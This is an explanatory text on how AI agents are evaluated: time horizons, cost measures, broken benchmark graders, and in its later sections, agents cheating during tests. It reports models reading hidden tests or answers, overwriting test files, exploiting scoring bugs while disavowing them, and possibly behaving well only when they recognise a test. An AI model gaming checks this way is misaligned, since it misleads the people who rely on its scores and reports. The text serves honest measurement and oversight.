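NIST's guidance offers a way to model the two sources of variation directly, using generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs). In a simple version, the chance $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ solves question $i$ depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

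$$\ln\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m - d_i$$

The software treats task difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates their spread, along with the models' abilities, from all the results together. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of succeeding, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance.

NIST's *New Report*, which announced the guidance, describes a test on 22 models and three benchmarks. GLMMs gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averages, but with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on further assumptions, such as the shape of the curve, though testers can check some of them against the data.

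The difficulty estimates are also useful in themselves, partly because an unexpectedly difficult question may be faulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were the hardest for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models.

### Tokens, time and money

A success rate also depends on how much the tester spends. Suppose one model solves a task 60% of the time at $6 a run, and another solves it 30% of the time at $1 a run. For $6, the cheaper model gets six attempts and succeeds at least once 88% of the time. The extra attempts help a programmer whose tests can pick out the one that worked, but not a bank, where the agent's first change to a customer's account is the one that counts.

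Some developers now publish costs with their scores. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The runs cost $75 in total, or about $1.29 per success, and the median run took 5.4 minutes. If each task had three runs, the one unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two fell on one or two tasks. The model would then have solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks in all three runs, a pass^3 of 86% or 90%.

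*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plots accuracy against cost on nine benchmarks and marks the Pareto frontier, the agents that no other agent beats on both measures. An agent below the frontier is a poor choice at any budget, even if its accuracy is high.

The same model can also appear at several points on such a chart, because developers let users choose how long it reasons. A score is therefore incomplete without the reasoning setting. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Fable 5 by 13.1 points on Agents' Last Exam. At a medium reasoning setting, its lead was 11.4 points, at about a quarter of the estimated cost.

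More effort doesn't always produce a better result. On ITBench-AA, where agents look for the causes of computer system failures, Artificial Analysis found that the number of turns per task varied almost threefold between models and that longer runs were not more accurate. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 performed about equally well on the banking tasks when they searched the documents through a command line. But GPT-5.2 used about 1.7 times as many tokens and took about nine times as long, which matters to a customer waiting for an answer.

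## Scoring by the length of the task

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024, and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.7% on Humanity's Last Exam in early 2026. These scores don't show which model is better, because the tests differ in difficulty. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every model on the same scale, based on how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts GPT-2's time horizon at about two seconds and GPT-5's at about three hours, which is about 5,400 times as long.

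### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can grade and that range from trivial to very long. The first suite had 170 tasks. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, 66 are single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and the last seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours.

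Next, METR times people on the tasks. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is five. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

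To test the model, METR first picks a scaffold using a small, separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main suite. The original study used around eight runs per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Reviewers look at runs that may involve cheating and correct the scores where necessary.

The results are a long list of passes and failures, each with a human time attached. METR fits a logistic curve to them, which can be written as

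$$\ln\frac{P(t)}{1-P(t)} = b\,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls each time task length doubles. When $t$ equals $h$, the right side is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The formula resembles NIST's model of ability and difficulty, except that difficulty comes from human working time.

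A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 1.6 hours. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below 8 hours, or $8 / 2^{2.31}$ hours.

| Human working time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 86% |
| 1.6 hours | 80% |
| 4 hours | 65% |
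| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 35% |
| 32 hours | 23% |

The example's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of the models in METR's first paper. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 1 instead of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 3.1 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ a lot in reliability.

METR estimates a confidence interval for each horizon by resampling its data. The tasks belong to about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks, according to METR (2026). METR draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval. Drawing whole families serves the same purpose as Miller's clustered standard errors, with a family of tasks as the cluster. In January 2026, METR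 put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes, with an interval from 117 to 480.

### What a horizon of two hours means

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go.

The testers had never seen the project before, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code may need much less time, so a two-hour score doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

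A task's length has to come from steps that depend on each other. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

The figure applies to software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and results in other domains are very different. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for science questions, contest maths and programming were between 50 and 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On OSWorld and WebArena, where agents operate a graphical interface, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. These measurements are from mid-2025, and current models do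 far better on all these AI benchmarks.

If an agent's horizon were the same across kinds of work, anyone could use it to predict how the agent would do on a new task without testing it on that task, as METR (2026) points out. Horizons differ between domains, so for now this works only for tasks similar to METR's.

### A new set of tasks

METR (2026) released a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others, usually because a description was confusing, the task allowed a shortcut or the scoring was wrong. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error range for the strongest models. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

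The same models got different horizons on the new suite. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of GPT-4's first version fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but found that this explained only a small part of the difference. Most of it came from the new mix of tasks and from chance.

Progress looked faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The table gives the horizon's doubling times and the yearly growth each one implies.

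| Models included | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (3.6 times a year) | 196 days (3.6 times) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (4.6 times) | 131 days (6.9 times) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days (10 times) | 89 days (17 times) |

The first row shows no change partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the second row, the change of tasks alone raises growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. METR's intervals for the two doubling times overlap, but extrapolating the two trends for two years gives forecasts that differ by a factor of more than two.

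### When models outgrow the tasks

Saturation pushes the top scores on an ordinary benchmark close together, but it makes the error range of a time horizon very wide. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops below half, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a length for which there are few or no tasks, and the crossing point depends on the curve's slope.

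A model that solves 65% of 16-hour tasks would have a horizon of about 47 hours if the slope is 0.4, 33 hours if it is 0.6 and 25 hours if it is 1. The data from shorter tasks aren't always enough to tell these slopes apart.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated only a lower bound of 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer. In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks.

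The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that the alarm about Mythos Preview "breaking" the chart was overdone, because the model had solved the suite only at 50% success and still had a long way to go at 80% or 95%. He was right that the suite could still measure reliability, since Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, well within the range the tasks cover. But a forecaster who wants to know the longest tasks a model sometimes completes needs the 50% figure, and METR could no longer measure it.

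Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing three people would cost at least $24,000, and many good programmers would have to leave their jobs for a month to take part.

### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new evaluation of the abilities that matter for AI research and development. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, says the new suite, TH2, includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original suite. On tasks whose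 results a program can check, the models' abilities were still growing exponentially.

The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

A year earlier, METR had rated models' evaluation designs as "clearly below the bar", but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". A borderline design may still need so much work that a researcher wouldn't use it, which could reconcile the two findings. The judges design evaluations for a living, so their standard is probably high.

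Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a program rewards the right answers. That works well for code and maths, but a program can't quickly check whether a research question is a good one, so models do worse on such tasks, as one would expect. Progress on these tasks is also harder to track, because a researcher's verdict on a design is not the pass-or-fail result that METR's curve requires. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the CORE-Bench study, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

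### Objections to the tasks

Critics had raised this limitation before METR's update. Witkin argues that the original tasks were too unlike real work to support conclusions about automation. A program grades them, a single mistake rarely carries a penalty, and the agent never has to coordinate with others or cope with a situation that changes on its own. METR had listed these differences itself and had scored the "messiness" of each task that takes a person at least a minute. No model at the time had a success rate above 30% on the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

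METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than paid work, and says that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. It has also found that agents do much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running test programs on it. So the disagreement is more about which number to emphasize than about the facts. The messy half of METR's tasks is closer to real work, but those tasks are still METR's own and graded automatically, so they don't measure real work either.

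Contamination is a separate problem. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST families that METR used, and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten had public tasks without solutions. He concludes that nearly two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination. But he counted families, and a family can have one task or 20, so the share of tasks may be quite different.

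Leaked solutions to the long tasks raise a model's time horizon, because the model would otherwise usually fail those tasks. METR requires providers that host open models to keep no data from its private tasks, which limits new leaks but can't undo old ones.

### Objections to the human times

Witkin's more serious criticism is of the human completion times that set the scale. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional networks. It also paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work and would make tasks look longer than they are. For the 97 HCAST tasks, it had 286 successful attempts, or about three per task.

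The pay included bonuses that countered the incentive to work slowly. One gave the fastest person on a task their hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a task that averages four hours, a tester who earns $100 an hour gains $100 by taking an extra hour but risks losing a $400 bonus. Witkin's point still holds for anyone who didn't expect to be fastest.

In November, an outside analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. The models' confidence intervals widened by only 14%. Having few testers per task is therefore a smaller problem than Witkin suggests, as long as their errors are random and partly cancel out.

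A systematic error in the human times would not cancel out. If all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, or about five months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR thinks its times are probably too long for experts because the testers had little context.

METR's treatment of failures has the opposite effect. It ignores attempts that the tester didn't finish, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take more than ten hours. ErnestScribbler found that including the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

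The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without making it steeper. The larger change between METR's two suites came from different tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not vary. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, though, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the unreleased data needed to test this.

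### Shorter horizons in real work

Two AI companies have published success rates for agents on their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures give a rough horizon if each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours. A logistic curve through the two October figures then crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon therefore doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are uncertain because they are extrapolated far below the shortest tasks in the calculation.

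The analyst Ramez Naam reached a similar result with more data in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI estimate uses success rates that Naam raised to allow for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools, and Google's figures come from the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that such charts badly mislead people about what AI can do.

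Part of that gap comes from how the comparison is made. Naam's benchmark figures are predictions from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, not METR measurements of these models. In that index, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The human times may also assume different levels of expertise. METR's testers were new to each project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even on the generous assumption that the companies' estimates refer to such experts and the full factor of ten applies, gaps of about three and four times remain.

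The rest may come from the messiness of real work. Success rates also vary too much by kind of work for a single time horizon to describe them all. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

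OpenAI's results and METR's can therefore both be right. METR measures how long a clean, checkable software task can be before agents fail half the time. A research manager who wants to know how much supervision the agents need should use OpenAI's figures, preferably those for the kind of work the agents will do.

### Improvement per dollar

A time horizon counts each attempt as a pass or a failure and doesn't set how much the agent may spend compared with a person. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, which addresses both limitations for problems with a continuous score, such as making a program run faster.

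METR plots improvement against money spent, with one curve for an agent and one for people. The costs include human labour, the agent's tokens and the computing time for experiments. Agents usually improve quickly at first and then stall, while people keep improving, so the curves cross. The expenditure horizon is the amount of money at which they cross. The agent achieves more than people do on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

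Even if an agent does better than people on the first thousand dollars of spending, running it again and again won't keep producing gains. METR compares improvements to apples on a tree. The agent picks the apples on the low branches cheaply but can't reach any higher, so a second run has nothing left to pick. People can reach the higher apples, though each one costs them more.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. Two prolific contributors told METR that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of work, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500 and calls the figure very uncertain.

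It then ran agents on the problem, starting from a record set in March 2026, with a budget of roughly $10,000 a run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports expenditure horizons between zero and about $3,300. At $3,300, an agent has gained about 1.3%, as much as a person would for the same money. Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5% in total and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent's best time is partly luck. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the best models' changes were good enough to use and that most were small adjustments to settings. For comparison, people had put an estimated $250,000 worth of work into the contest.

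The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. An agent that quickly gains 1% and then stalls has a horizon of $2,500, but it would be $5,000 if human work cost twice as much. METR argues that the ranking of the models would stay mostly the same if the assumed cost were wrong. It also describes a related measure, the cost saving, which is the money the agent saves up to the point where switching to people becomes cheaper. If the agent spent $500 on its 1%, the saving is $2,000.

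The method suits only some problems. Progress has to come in regular small steps, since a field with one breakthrough every few months gives no smooth curve. Progress must also be cheap to check, which excludes training methods whose benefits appear only after spending millions of dollars. The starting point is also hard to choose. If it is too recent, earlier agents may already have made the easy gains, and if it is too old, the model may have learned the later solutions in training. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train on the NanoGPT contest.

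This measure would eventually stop working too, but for a different reason from the time horizon. Once agents are cheaper than people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and there is no horizon to report. METR would then measure agents as it measures people, in dollars per 1% of improvement. The models METR tested were far from that point, but The Decoder notes that they did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

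METR compared only agents working alone with people working alone, but most researchers use agents as assistants. A person who delegates well should do better than either, though METR points to earlier research in which people did worse with AI than without it. Giving the same researchers a problem with and without AI would settle the question, but METR considers such an experiment difficult to organise.

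## Faulty graders and forbidden shortcuts

A time horizon is calculated from passes and failures assigned by a grader. If the grader is often wrong, the horizon is wrong too, and so is any other score. Graders can reject good work, as the narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified did, or accept bad work, for example because no test covers the part that the agent got wrong.

### What each error does to a score

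Suppose an agent really succeeds in a share $s$ of its attempts. If the grader rejects a share $\alpha$ of the good attempts and accepts a share $\beta$ of the bad ones, then

$$\text{score} = s(1-\alpha) + (1-s)\beta$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 10%, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time scores 82%, and one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 18%. The strong agent loses points because the grader rejects some of its many successes, and the weak one gains points because the grader accepts some of its many failures. The real gap of 80 points shrinks to 64. A perfect agent scores only 90%, and an agent that never succeeds still scores 10%.

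A tester who knew both error rates could calculate $s$, but testers rarely know them. The rates can also differ between agents, because an agent that looks for gaps in the tests will get more bad work accepted than one that doesn't.

Graders of long, open-ended tasks are prone to both rejecting correct solutions and accepting wrong ones. A school-maths problem has one right answer, but a programmer can add a feature in many correct ways, and whoever wrote the tests usually had one of them in mind. Suppose a task has 20 requirements with one check each, and each check wrongly rejects 2% of correct solutions, independently of the others. Then 33% of correct solutions fail at least one check. Dropping half the checks would cut this to 18%, but the grader would miss mistakes on ten requirements.

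### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up SWE-bench Verified. The tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are longer but also come from the histories of software projects. Hidden tests check whether the agent's code works. The best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

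An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task repeatedly. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from ones a competent programmer could fill. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other review, five experienced software engineers judged each task before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

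The faults were of four kinds:

- The tests insist on details of the code that the instructions never specify.
- The instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that nobody could reasonably infer.
- The instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.
- The tests cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Low coverage lets bad work pass, and the other faults cause good work to fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project. The instructions specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

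The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers chose as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. The true share could be higher than either figure. Low coverage is easy to miss because a test that accepts bad work produces an ordinary-looking pass rather than a failure that someone could investigate, and neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

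As with SWE-bench Verified, the top score is hard to explain if so many tasks were broken. A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even if the best model passed all 482 tasks that the engineers did not call broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Low coverage was the main fault in only about 69 of the broken tasks, so the model passed at least 36 tasks whose faults should have worked against it. It may have memorized or guessed the solutions, or found the original code during the test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already seen some models copy the solution from a project's recorded history, and it dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June.

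According to The Decoder, the replacement raised GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation without naming another benchmark. It blames the source of the tasks. Programmers wrote the original descriptions and tests for colleagues they could discuss the details with, and they wrote many of the tests to check one particular change. OpenAI would prefer that experienced developers write new benchmarks for the purpose. The audit also gives some cause for hope, because AI agents now make this kind of checking affordable. The agents' labels for the type of fault overlapped with the engineers' in 74% of cases.

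### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues had already published a checklist for such faults in 2025, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. They separate two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has solved the task.

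The first condition fails in τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent that does nothing passes 38% of them, without looking up a booking or applying the airline's rules. An agent could pass another 2% by printing the whole database, because the grader checked only that the right text appeared somewhere in the reply.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten well-known benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and none met every standard for reporting results. Some of the errors were large:

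| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics chips) | Tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an unchecked model as judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
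| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The OSWorld fault appeared after the benchmark's release, so a grader that was once right can become wrong without anyone touching it.

Zhu and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that 24% of the top 50 places in the SWE-bench Verified ranking were wrong because the tests had accepted faulty code.

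### What counts as cheating

In some of these cases an agent could pass by accident, and in others it would have to look for a way around the task. Cheating means reaching the scored goal by a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend. It happens during the test, unlike contamination, which happens during training. NIST distinguishes agents that look up the solution, for example online or in files the testers left accessible, from agents that satisfy the grader without doing the task.

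NIST counts any solution that goes against the evaluator's intent as cheating, even if the agent doesn't know it is breaking a rule, because the score is misleading either way. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that keeps to the spirit of the instructions can score lower than one that doesn't.

The agent's understanding matters more for judging whether it can be trusted. For that reason, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks whose context makes it clear that they should do the work themselves, such as a job interview. An agent that comes across a clue to the answer while exploring its surroundings cheats only if it then follows the clue.

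Ignorance does not explain all cheating. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, although they disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them. ("Reward hacking" is a common name for cheating, from the rewards that models receive in reinforcement learning.)

### How often agents cheat

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find a secret string in a simulated computer system while staying within a stated scope and set of rules. Nobody prompted them to cheat. A language model then read the record of every run and looked for actions that broke the rules.

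All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI suspects that how a company trains its models matters more.

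AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model can miss cases. If it caught 80% of attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's true rate would be about 16%.

The rates count attempts to cheat, and most attempts may fail. In NIST's 2025 tests, successful cheating was fairly rare and attempts were much more common. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity competition tasks, in which 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%) had used published solutions or tampered with tests. Removing that share of successes would lower a score of 50% to 48.3%.

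Cheating rates are much higher when testers deliberately give models a chance to cheat. CheatBench does this in ten kinds of work, from mathematical research to board games, with tasks hard enough to encourage shortcuts. Averaged over the ten categories, the cheating rate ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. (One category, which measures whether a model shifts its estimates to please the user, is scored differently.) Rates also differed sharply between categories. GPT-6 Astra never cheated on the software tasks but always cheated on tedious calculations that it was supposed to do without code.

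The results depended heavily on the set-up. Phan and colleagues ran six models with their developers' scaffolds and with Terminus 2. Muse Spark 1.3's average rose from 41.6% to 96.6% with Terminus 2, while GPT-6 Astra's fell slightly, from 51.7% to 49.2%. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers replaced an instruction to beat the best chess programs with one to show chess ability against other players. A rate from one test is therefore a poor predictor of the rate in another.

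The newest figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, at 62.8%.

The differences among the best models are less certain. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports five runs per scenario, or 125 runs per model. A rate of 0.8% is one run in 125, and its Wilson interval extends to about 4.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 has a rate of 4.1%, with a published interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The two models could easily have the same true rate, but neither could plausibly have one as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash's.

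| Test | What the rate counts | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, five models | Cyber runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1% (GPT-5.4) |
| Phan and colleagues, nine models | Attempts to cheat where testers had planted an opportunity | 11% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78% (Grok 4.7) |
| Gray Swan, 20 models | Runs of ordinary tasks with cheating | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

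Of the three models in both of the last two tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had a low rate in each, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had high ones. The order of the models seems to carry over between tests better than their rates do.

A low rate can also mean that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. In its safety report, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI notes more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. On CheatBench, though, agents that said they suspected their honesty was being tested did not cheat less. Phan and colleagues add that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

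### Three time horizons for one model

Testers who find cheating have to decide how to score it. For most benchmarks this choice changes the result by a few points, but in June 2026 it made a time horizon unusable. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In some cases the model accessed hidden tests or hidden code that contained the expected answer.

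METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure. It also calculated the horizon with those runs left out and with those runs counted as successes. A small invented example shows what each rule assumes. An agent tries a task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Let $q$ be the share of the cheating runs that would have succeeded if the agent had worked honestly. Its honest success rate would then be

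$$\frac{4 + 3q}{10}$$

Each scoring rule amounts to a guess about $q$:

| Cheating runs | Implied value of $q$ | Score in the example | GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 0 | 40% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 4/7, as in the honest runs | 57% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 1 | 70% | over 270 hours | none given |

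Counting cheating as failure underestimates what a model can do, because it may cheat on tasks that it could have solved. But it is the right way to measure how often the model does the job as specified, since a run that passes the tests by cheating is useless to someone who needs a working program. Cheating runs that the reviewers miss still count as successes, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

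Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well in those runs as in the others. Agents probably cheat more when honest work is going badly, so the remaining runs would be disproportionately the easy ones and the score would be too high. Leaving runs out also discards data on the long tasks, where METR needs it most. Several of those tasks had no runs left, which is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

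Counting the runs as successes gives the highest estimate, but it is the least defensible way to measure software skill because it gives a model that finds the expected answer the same credit as one that writes a difficult program. Finding a hidden answer sometimes takes skill, so the estimate could be informative about another ability, but METR's scale does not measure that ability.

Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 20 months of progress at the rate METR measured for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days. The choice of rule also changes the ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview under the usual rule. Under either of the other rules, the model's estimate would be well above both.

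METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on the general trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. That is reasonable, but the time-horizon test therefore contributed little to the judgement. METR could also interpret the low figure with more confidence than the high one, because estimates above 16 hours rest on only a handful of tasks.

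The direct way to find $q$ is to close the loopholes and run the same tasks again. That takes time, and AISI warns that fast release schedules leave outside evaluators with little time. Testers who can't rerun the tasks can publish the result under more than one rule, as METR did, along with the number of cheating runs. A reader who sees only one of the three figures can't tell how much the result depends on the rule.

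### Catching cheating runs

The most thorough check is for people to read the transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote and did. AISI does this for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results, but it can't rule out methods that nobody noticed. Reading transcripts is also slow, especially for long tasks.

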